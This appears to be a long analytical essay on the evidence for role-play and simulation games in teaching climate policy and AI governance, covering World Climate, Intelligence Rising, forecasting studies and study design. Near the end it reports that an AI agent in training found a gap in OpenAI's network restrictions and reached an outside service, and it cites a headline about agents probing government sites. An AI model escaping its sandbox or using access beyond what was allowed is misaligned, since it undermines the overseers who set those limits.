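The most useful evidence comes from World Climate, a mock UN negotiation. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) analyses 39 sessions with 2,042 participants, from middle-school pupils to executives. Each session took one and a half to three hours.

The facilitator, playing a senior UN official, gives a short talk on climate change. Six delegations then negotiate and pledge emissions cuts, and the facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model that shows the expected warming. In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short of the 2 °C target. Players ask why, the facilitator explains, and they negotiate again. A debrief ends the session.

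Much of the players' surprise is about how carbon dioxide accumulates. Emissions are about twice as large as the amount that land and oceans remove, so the gas builds up like water in a bath whose tap runs faster than its drain. A small cut in emissions does not stop the rise. Players who have pledged a modest cut see the concentration keep rising on the screen, which gives them a reason to want the explanation.

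The researchers surveyed players shortly before and after the session. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect size is the change divided by the typical spread of scores between people. The researchers treat 0.3 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| What the survey covered | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 74 | 85 | 0.27 |
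| Knowing its likely impacts | 89 | 92 | 0.35 |
| Understanding accumulation | 33 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Feeling that it is urgent | 74 | 79 | 0.38 |
| Feeling hopeful | 61 | 65 | 0.20 |
| Intending to act | 81 | 85 | 0.28 |

Every measure improved by a small to modest amount. The gain on accumulation is the most impressive because even highly educated adults commonly misunderstand it. But the average score afterwards was still only 50, so many players left without understanding the idea that the computer model illustrates best.

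The answers also show how self-reports can make a change sound larger. After the session, 81% of respondents said their motivation to address climate change had increased a little or a lot. The average score for intending to act, measured before and after, rose by 4 points. Both figures can be accurate, but a teacher who reads only the first will expect too much of the session.

World Climate players who came to feel more urgency or more hope also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but gains in knowledge had no significant link with that intention. A test of facts would therefore miss much of the game's effect. An AI game could likewise make students more worried about a race without improving their understanding of how one works, so a teacher who wants to improve that understanding has to test for it.

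### How far the climate results can be trusted

Only 42% of participants completed both surveys well enough to be included. Under the deliberately pessimistic assumption that everyone else learned nothing, the 17-point gain on accumulation would shrink to about 7 points for the whole group. The researchers found similar results when they left out the sessions with the lowest response rates, and people who finished both surveys differed in few ways at the start from those who dropped out.

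More than half of the participants had chosen a climate event or course, but people who had to play as part of an unrelated programme made similar gains. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as those who favoured it.

The researchers also report large gains among people who began with low scores and none among those who began with high ones. On urgency, the lowest third rose from 59 to 69, while the highest third fell from 88 to 87. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, since people near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Regression to the mean probably contributed too, because people who score unusually low or high once tend to score nearer the average the next time, whatever happens in between. It cannot explain the whole gain, because the overall average also rose, but it may make the game look more effective for low scorers than it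 is.

The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Players heard a talk, read a briefing, used a computer model, bargained with one another and took part in a debrief. Any of these could have produced the gains, including the talk, which is ordinary teaching. Rooney-Varga and colleagues suggest that future studies could compare the game with traditional methods and test whether answering the first survey makes people more alert during the game. They didn't follow up with players later, so nobody knows how many still understood accumulation the next term or did any of the things they intended.

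Climate Interactive's *Peer reviewed research* lists two later papers, one from 2025 on a climate role-play and one from 2026 on a climate simulation for decision-makers. Its *New Study* reports that results were consistent across people with different backgrounds and political values. Climate Interactive distributes the simulations, and its executive director is on the research team. In interviews summarised in UMass Lowell's *How participatory simulation motivates climate action*, players said that World Climate was more engaging than lectures. They also described working out solutions together as central to the experience, which is some reason to think that the role-play adds something to the computer model. These are the players' own accounts, though, and they had not attended a lecture on the same material for comparison.

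AI governance games also have no equivalent of World Climate's climate model, which is the most obvious way that game teaches. The model closely reproduces historical records going back to 1850, so players have good reason to change their minds when its results contradict what they believed. In an AI game, the contradicting results come from dice or a facilitator. Learning gains from World Climate are therefore a weak guide to gains from AI governance games.

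### Why comparisons disagree

In studies that compare interactive teaching with something else, the results vary by topic. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested critical understanding of AI in three groups, which were given interactive simulations, static material or a basic control. The simulation group improved significantly on most topics, and the basic control group improved less.

However, the static material also worked well. On one topic, the average score for identifying the problem rose from 0.37 to 0.70 in the static group and from 0.46 to 0.65 in the interactive group. The static group had more room to improve because it started lower, but it also finished slightly ahead. The simulations were for individuals and had no role-play, so the comparison is not evidence about bargaining with other people. It does show how misleading a before-and-after design can be, because someone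 who tested only the interactive group would have reported a solid gain and probably credited the interactivity.

Lecturers in international relations have also compared role-play with conventional classes, some using exam scores, and their results conflict. One reason is that "conventional teaching" can mean very different kinds of class. A game will look better compared with a dull lecture than with a well-run case discussion in which students also have to commit to a decision and defend it.

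Tests often don't measure what the game is meant to teach. Suppose one group of students spends three hours in a game learning how hard it is to trust a rival's promise, while another attends a lecture on the EU's AI Act. If the exam asks for the Act's date and scope, the lecture group will score higher. If it asks students to find the weak clause in an unfamiliar treaty, the players may score higher. Both results would be correct, because the two exams test different things.

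The comparison also depends on whether learning is measured per activity or per hour. If a three-hour game raised scores by 12 points and a one-hour case discussion raised them by 6, the game would teach more per activity but less per hour, and two researchers could publish opposite conclusions from the same numbers. *Simulating Multilateral Treaty Making in the Teaching of International Law* (McCormack and Simpson, 1999) describes a mock negotiation over the statute of an international criminal court, which works best over a whole day. McCormack and Simpson believe that students teach themselves more slowly than a lecturer could, but more effectively. It is easy to accept that students learn more slowly this way, but the claim that they learn more effectively rests on the authors' experience.

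These two teachers are also a good example of how much the teacher can matter. Both had advised the Australian government at real negotiations, and they gave students delegations' statements that were hard to obtain elsewhere. They report that every run of the exercise succeeded and that shy students spoke more freely in later classes. They may well be right about their own classes, but another lecturer with the same script and no such experience might get a different result, and a third might do equally well by lecturing with the same passion.

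World Climate offers a partial check on this. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions, and facilitators who had learned from online materials or a training course ran the rest. Gains in hope were larger when the team ran the session, but the facilitator's training made no consistent difference to the other gains. This is encouraging for teachers who plan to use a simulation someone else designed, at least if it comes with a detailed guide and prepared slides.

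Novelty may also make games look more effective than they are. Students may prepare harder for a single role-play in a lecture course than they would if they played every week. A study of one session cannot separate this effect from that of the format. A teacher could run three games during a course and see whether students learn as much from the third as from the first. If they learn more, the benefit of practice probably outweighs the loss of novelty.

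### Does the debrief do the teaching?

Teachers who use simulations rarely doubt the value of a debrief. In the roundtable led by Kesgin and colleagues, Nakissa Jahanbani of the US Military Academy argues that debriefs are important, and Kesgin concludes that an effective game requires one. The experts Wallace and Bollfrass consulted agreed, and so did the students in Vykopal's cybersecurity exercises, who wanted more debriefing. These are all opinions of people who like simulations and have seen debriefs go well.

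We cannot tell from World Climate how much students learn from the debrief, because every session followed the same protocol and ended with one. Some of the teaching seems to happen earlier, though. The facilitator explains how carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere just after the first pledges have failed, when players still have another round in which to use the explanation. In many AI games, by contrast, players learn the most important facts, such as who was cheating, only after play ends.

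A teacher can test the debrief without depriving anyone of it. After play, half the tables answer a short question about a new case before their debrief, and the other half answer it afterwards. If the tables that answer afterwards do clearly better, the debrief is helping. If there is no difference, the teacher could try giving part of the explanation between turns to see whether that helps more. The test measures only the immediate effect, since every table has had a debrief by the end of the day.

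### A study that one department could run

The simplest useful study compares two sections of the same course. Both do the same reading and spend the same number of hours in class. One section plays a game, and the other discusses a written case about the same problem. Afterwards, all the students analyse an unfamiliar situation, and three months later they analyse a different one.

This version has a serious flaw. If the game section meets at ten in the morning with an energetic lecturer and the other meets at five in the afternoon, nobody can tell what caused the difference. The sections should therefore swap formats for a second topic, using, for example, the five-country treaty negotiation and the escaped-agent crisis described earlier:

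| Topic | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a treaty can be verified | Plays the negotiation | Discusses a written case |
| How to act before the facts are clear | Discusses a written case | Plays the crisis exercise |

Each lecturer now runs one game and one case discussion, and each student takes part in both, so an able group or a gifted lecturer helps both formats equally. The case discussion has to be good, with roles for students to argue and a decision at the end, or the study will only show that games work better than boring classes.

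A test question for the treaty topic might read:

> Three countries agree not to train AI models that can design viruses. Inspectors may visit any laboratory but no data centre. You are an adviser to the smallest of the three. Would you advise it to sign? Which change to the text would matter most, and what evidence would change your mind?

An assistant should first delete phrases that reveal which format a student had, such as "like Borea in our game". Two markers who do not know the format could then score each answer on the −1, 0 and 1 scale for four points: whether it explains why a country might cheat even though it wants the treaty to survive, whether it sees that the inspectors are looking in the wrong place, whether the proposed change would fix that, and whether the evidence could distinguish cheating from compliance. The department needs two such questions for each topic. Half the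 students answer the first question straight away and the second after three months, and the other half answer them in the opposite order.

This design compares each student's result after a game with the same student's result after a case discussion. It has no test before teaching, because an early test could alert students to what matters. The department should name the three-month test as the main one before anybody plays, so that it isn't tempted to announce whichever of the two tests favours the game.

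### How many students it would take

A common rule of thumb gives the number of students needed in each group as 16 divided by the square of the effect size. A study with that many students has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

| Advantage of the game over the other class | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|
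| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.35 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

If a department compared two sections of 40 students that didn't swap teaching methods, it could reliably detect only an advantage of at least about 0.63 standard deviations. That is much larger than any average gain in World Climate, and those were gains over no teaching.

The swap greatly reduces the number of students needed because it compares each student with themselves. The total is 16 × (1 − r) divided by the square of the effect size, where r is the correlation between a student's two scores. If r is 0.5, a total of 65 students is enough to detect an effect size of 0.35, compared with 260 split between two separate groups.

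Students at the same table share a game, so their answers tend to be similar and each adds less information. With tables of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within tables, the study would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many students, or about 125 instead of 65. With 80 students, the smallest advantage it could detect would be about 0.44, or about 0.52 if three in ten skipped the test three months later. Fewer students would skip that test if it were part of a final exam.

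Repeating the study for three years would bring in 240 students and lower the detectable advantage to about 0.25, if nobody dropped out. Several universities could recruit that many in one year by agreeing on the same games, cases and questions. Even 240 students might be too few to show a difference. If a game produced a gain of 0.35 and a good case discussion produced 0.25, detecting the difference of 0.1 would take about 1,500 students, even with the swap.

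A department that compares a simulation with other teaching among 80 students and finds no significant difference should publish the range of effects consistent with its data, which will probably include both a useful benefit and a small loss. If much larger studies narrowed that range to near zero, teachers could choose between a game and a case discussion based on preparation time, cost and student preference.

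## Can a game teach its designer's assumptions as if they were facts?

A test can show that students remember a game's lessons, but not that the lessons are true. A game can persuade even the people who run it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the game Intelligence Rising made them much more worried about an AI race, especially about a losing country attacking the leader. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, as long as an agreement protects the independence of Western states. Yet they had helped write the rules behind these scenarios and had decided the results of many of the attacks.

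If one group after another decides that the losing side should attack, that is still some evidence about how people reason in that position, because the designers did not choose how people would react. But the designers did set how much the winner gains and how the dice settle an attack, and a player experiences the rules and the reactions as one story.

An invented example shows how much such choices matter. A team can deploy its most advanced AI now or wait one turn to make it safer. If it waits, a rival has a 30% chance of winning first.

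| Version of the game | Chance the AI is safe now | Chance it is safe after waiting | Chance of winning by deploying now | Chance of winning by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 63% |

Students will probably learn from version A that hesitating is foolish, and from version B that rushing is foolish. Both groups reason correctly from made-up numbers, and nobody knows which version is closer to reality.

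### Where the assumptions come in

A designer makes some of the most important assumptions by choosing the teams. Intelligence Rising has teams for large companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. Start-ups appear in the game only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that small start-ups were developing the most innovative AI. They chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and assumed the partnership would last.

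One of the designers' main messages for policymakers is that a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, hold most of the power to steer AI. This may well be true, but a game with four powerful teams would make it look true even if it weren't. The designers' early experiments with other roles can't show whether it is, because the facilitator decided what each role could achieve.

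The rules and the facilitator's rulings have similar effects later in the game:

| Feature of the game | What players then see | What they might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| New AI products create problems faster than governments can act | Governments fall behind | Real governments always will |
| The American team needs an extra dice roll to nationalise a company | China takes control of its company more easily | Centralised states manage AI better |
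| The facilitator may announce a breakthrough as an independent discovery | Several teams finish at once | No lead in AI can last |
| The facilitator secretly offers each signatory a chance to cheat | Somebody cheats | AI treaties don't work |
| The dice decide whether the AI is safe even if everyone keeps an agreement | Careful players sometimes lose | Survival is a matter of luck |

Some of these conclusions may be partly true, but the games are poor evidence for them. Researchers can also move quickly from a game's rules to policy advice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that deception is expected in a zero-sum game, but then use the players' deception to argue for rigorous audits of AI companies. They also advise the United States to prepare legal options for nationalisation early. Both ideas may be sensible, but there are better arguments for them than the results of a game.

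The dice represent what the designers don't know, but they are easy to mistake for luck. The facilitators write that almost every game leaves humanity's survival to a dice roll, which they call unacceptable. That is a reasonable view of the real world, but the roll is in the game because the designers put it there. The facilitators also differed slightly in how they judged whether an advanced AI was safe. If one required a 3 or higher on a six-sided die and another a 5 or higher, two equally careful groups would survive 67% and 33% of the time.

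The designers made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median estimates, partly to make players consider that it might be faster than they expected, and partly because a short timeline kept the politics familiar. Avin and colleagues pointed out this bias in every debrief. Real progress up to 2024 turned out closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates, so a player in 2020 who discounted the game's pace after the debrief ended up with a worse forecast than one who believed it. The game's pace was closer by accident, which is no reason to trust the game on treaties or invasions.

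### Who made the game, and who played it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that this meant "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They recruit new facilitators through their professional networks, and the three facilitators in the study are similar in age, gender and academic background. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on such risks, provided the study's initial funding.

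Most of the players were also already interested in AI risk. This weakens one of the game's main safeguards, the debrief in which players record their disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. Players who all think advanced AI is probably dangerous are unlikely to object when the facilitator sets a high chance of disaster, while a group of sceptical economists might object often.

AI Futures Project, which organises the AI 2027 exercise, also has strong views. Its *How to pace the US frontier* discusses how the United States could control the timing of the most advanced AI to minimise existential risk. A group with a policy to promote can still design a fair game, but students should know about the policy before they play. The same applies to a game from an AI company or a defence ministry, whose assumptions would probably lean the other way.

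### What does it mean if China plays "more responsibly"?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China's players typically acted more responsibly and predictably than the American team. For example, China's players assigned researchers to safety and raised the subject with American companies. Elsewhere, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say only that China was at least as diligent as the United States. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Players became more confident in their roles over the years, but the facilitators doubt that greater confidence means greater accuracy.

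The game could make China look responsible even if no player knew anything about the real China. The American team faces regular elections and the Chinese team has no equivalent, so China is more predictable by design. The Chinese company also cooperates readily with its government. Players who know little about Chinese politics tend to fall back on their own opinions, and because many of them worry about AI risk, the China they play worries about it too.

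Less flattering stereotypes can enter a game in the same way. In about a third of the more recent games, the supposedly responsible Chinese team invaded Taiwan. The facilitators also describe an AI built by China as spreading Chinese values and one built by the United States as spreading Western ones. Students could easily come away seeing two opposed civilisations, which makes an agreement between them harder to imagine.

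The finding is therefore evidence of how a particular group of Westerners imagines China. This could be useful, because some Western officials may imagine China the same way, but it can't be used to predict what the Chinese government would do. A teacher can look for stereotypes by giving two tables role cards that are identical except that one set uses real country names and the other uses invented ones. If "China" invades its neighbour more often than an invented country with the same goals and resources, the difference probably comes from the students' assumptions about China. The teacher would need several pairs of tables to rule out chance.

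### Does talk of a race encourage racing?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that describing the development of powerful AI as a race may encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and may make conflict more likely. They also look at other descriptions that might encourage cooperation. Cave has worked at the same Cambridge centre as Avin, one of the designers of Intelligence Rising.

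The earlier payoff table for two developers shows how this could happen. In the version where a lone racer gets 3 points, slowing down makes sense only if the rival is at least 50% likely to slow down too. If constant talk of a race lowers a developer's estimate of that chance from 60% to 40%, it races, even though the payoffs haven't changed. If a lone racer gets 5, however, racing is the better choice whatever the developer believes, so a different story wouldn't change its decision. The criticism is therefore strongest where cooperation depends on trust.

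Grace (2026) raises a deeper objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepting that companies are going fast and say they are racing, but arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. Designers who award victory to the first team with a safe, radically transformative AI have assumed before play starts that racing is in a team's interest. They do include the chance that the AI is unsafe, but a team still can't win by staying out of the race.

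There seems to be no study of whether race games make players more willing to race. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more afraid of a race, and the idea of a race can also be an argument for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports on a petition that some OpenAI researchers signed. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the expected acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it down. Leaving the race out of a course would also mislead students, because companies and governments talk and act as if they were in one.

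### The people without a role

No team in Intelligence Rising plays Taiwan, so the facilitator and the teams playing larger powers decide what happens to it. The public appears mostly as a stability score, so a student who has only played a president may learn to see mass unemployment as a drop in that score from 6 to 5.

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful actors instead of people with marginalised points of view. They note that other role-plays have built empathy with such people and suggest extending the game in that direction. Their reason for focusing on powerful actors is fair, because a game about who controls advanced AI needs to include the organisations that control it.

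Adding a small state does little good if its player can only make speeches. The role needs something the larger players want. In the five-country treaty exercise, for example, the treaty can't pass on the votes of the two AI powers alone, so the smaller countries have something to bargain with. An affected public could have a similar power, such as a vote that removes a government or a strike that closes a data centre. These powers are assumptions too, and a designer could make them unrealistically strong.

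### What designers and teachers can do

Teachers can point out a game's biases in the debrief, but only the ones they know about. Avin and colleagues warned players about the speed of progress, which turned out to be the assumption that least needed a warning. A warning in the debrief also comes after several hours of vivid experience. It may work better to hand out a one-page list of the main assumptions before play and ask each student to mark the one they believe least. In the debrief, students can work out how the game would have gone without that assumption.

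Changing one of a game's assumptions and playing again is more convincing than a warning about them. The two AI 2027 games, one with a cautious American government and one with a cautious Chinese government, ended in opposite ways. Students who have seen both endings are less likely to treat either as a prediction. A class without time for two full games could play only the last turn twice, with different odds that the AI is safe. Variants from one team will still share that team's deeper beliefs, such as that very powerful AI is close. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own games so that people can compare the lessons.

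Designers can also give players a realistic way to cooperate, such as a shared victory if nobody deploys an unsafe AI and stability stays above 5. But a game that always rewards cooperation is as biased as one that never does. Avin and colleagues found that cooperation on safety was consistently helpful and often necessary for everyone to reach a good outcome, though that finding also depends on how the facilitators resolved the players' actions. A fairer game would allow both agreements that work and agreements that leave players worse off, so that players have to judge the terms.

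Swapping roles helps with a bias that comes from the players. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people interpreted the same briefing material differently depending on the role they had received. A student who has spent four hours as the American president may think China's demands are unreasonable only because of that role. Ten minutes arguing China's case from its role card would be an easy remedy.

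### Can role-play predict real decisions?

Supporters of role-play can answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that it has predicted real decisions. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting how six real disputes ended. One group read a description and used their own judgement, and 21 game theorists did the same using their expertise. Members of the third group, mostly university students, each played one role and negotiated with the other characters until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions for each dispute.

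| What the dispute was about | Guessing at random | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government support for artists | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's proposed sales partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's response to criticism of a drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
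| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six disputes, which is impressive for groups of students who had an hour. The size of the advantage is less certain, because leaving out one dispute, the sales partnership, cuts the average gap from about 36 points to 29. Role-players still got the artists' dispute wrong seven times out of ten, and game theorists did better than role-players on the drug company dispute.

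Later work produced similar figures. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) covered eight disputes, five of them from earlier research, so it is only partly a new test. Role-play predictions were right 62% of the time, against 32% for students using their own judgement and 31% for game theorists. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reports 60% accuracy for novice role-players across nine disputes. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy, which is encouraging for classroom use. It also reports 45% accuracy for forecasters who systematically compared a dispute with similar past ones, a method that needs no role-players.

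J. Scott Armstrong, Green's co-author and the forecasting researcher mentioned earlier, had collected much of the data for four of the six original disputes. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), he argues that flaws in Green's study favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage is probably larger than the study found. He may be right, but he had a stake in the method. He also wrote the description of the drug dispute and invented details to emphasise how extreme the case was. Every group read the same description, so the invented details don't explain why role-players beat unaided judges, but they show that even a test of role-play's accuracy can contain its designer's choices.

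The supporters' favourite stories are weaker evidence. Armstrong tells of role-players who predicted that limited bombing in the Vietnam War would fail, and it did. Green describes executives at a New Zealand electricity company who acted out their competitors' behaviour, didn't believe the result and later regretted it. People remember the role-plays that came true, so these stories can't show how often role-play is wrong.

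The results only partly apply to AI games. Each of Green's disputes ended in a decision from a short list, made by people with familiar motives such as pay or profit. Nobody can write a complete list of what governments might do about superintelligence, and none of the six disputes was between rival governments. An AI game also depends on things that nobody decides, such as whether a system is safe, and students playing a game can't predict those.

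Role-play is also less reliable for predicting how longer games will end. If it is right about one decision 62% of the time, and a scenario depends on five such decisions in a row, it will get all five right only about 9% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Role-play could therefore be useful for predicting how a government would answer a specific offer next month, and still be a poor guide to how a ten-year scenario will end.

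### Did AI companies behave like the players in 2026?

Two events in 2026 seem to contradict the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause, its second halt in three months, around 25 September and expects to pause again. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

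At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

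OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training models that were unfinished or not yet begun, whereas a team in the game has a finished system that could win immediately. The 2026 decisions are closer to the earlier pauses that some teams agreed to, although those teams paused together and the two companies acted separately. Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This delays deployment, but the company doesn't expect the next model to end the competition.

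Waiting also has different consequences in the game. A turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years, which is about 17 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks and 120 times as long as OpenAI's wider pause of roughly six days. A team can't stop for two weeks, fix a problem and carry on, though many real decisions about caution may be of that kind.

Real companies also face people who have no role in the game. Before OpenAI's September pause, lawmakers and technical experts had been pressing AI companies to slow down, and employees had signed the petition. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock market debut, so it also had new shareholders to consider. Nobody outside the companies can say how much any of this influenced either decision.

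The two cases show that a developer can think it is in a race and still slow down alone. Amodei still says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded that cooperation usually comes only when governments impose it. In 2026, by contrast, companies slowed down while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A student who had only played the game might have thought this impossible.

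But two companies briefly slowing down is far from an agreement. Steven Adler, who played the AI in the session described earlier, was asked about temporary slowdowns at AI companies in early September, before either of these decisions. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection also applies to the later decisions, since each company chose when to stop and when to start again.

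The result is quite firm, but only within the game. If about 40 games each offered the choice once and no team ever waited, the true rate of waiting among such players is probably below about 7%. Another hundred games under the same rules would make that estimate more precise but no more relevant to OpenAI or Anthropic. Designers would learn more by adding a shorter delay. If teams accepted a one-month pause but still refused a two-year one, the original finding would mostly reflect how heavily the rules penalize waiting.
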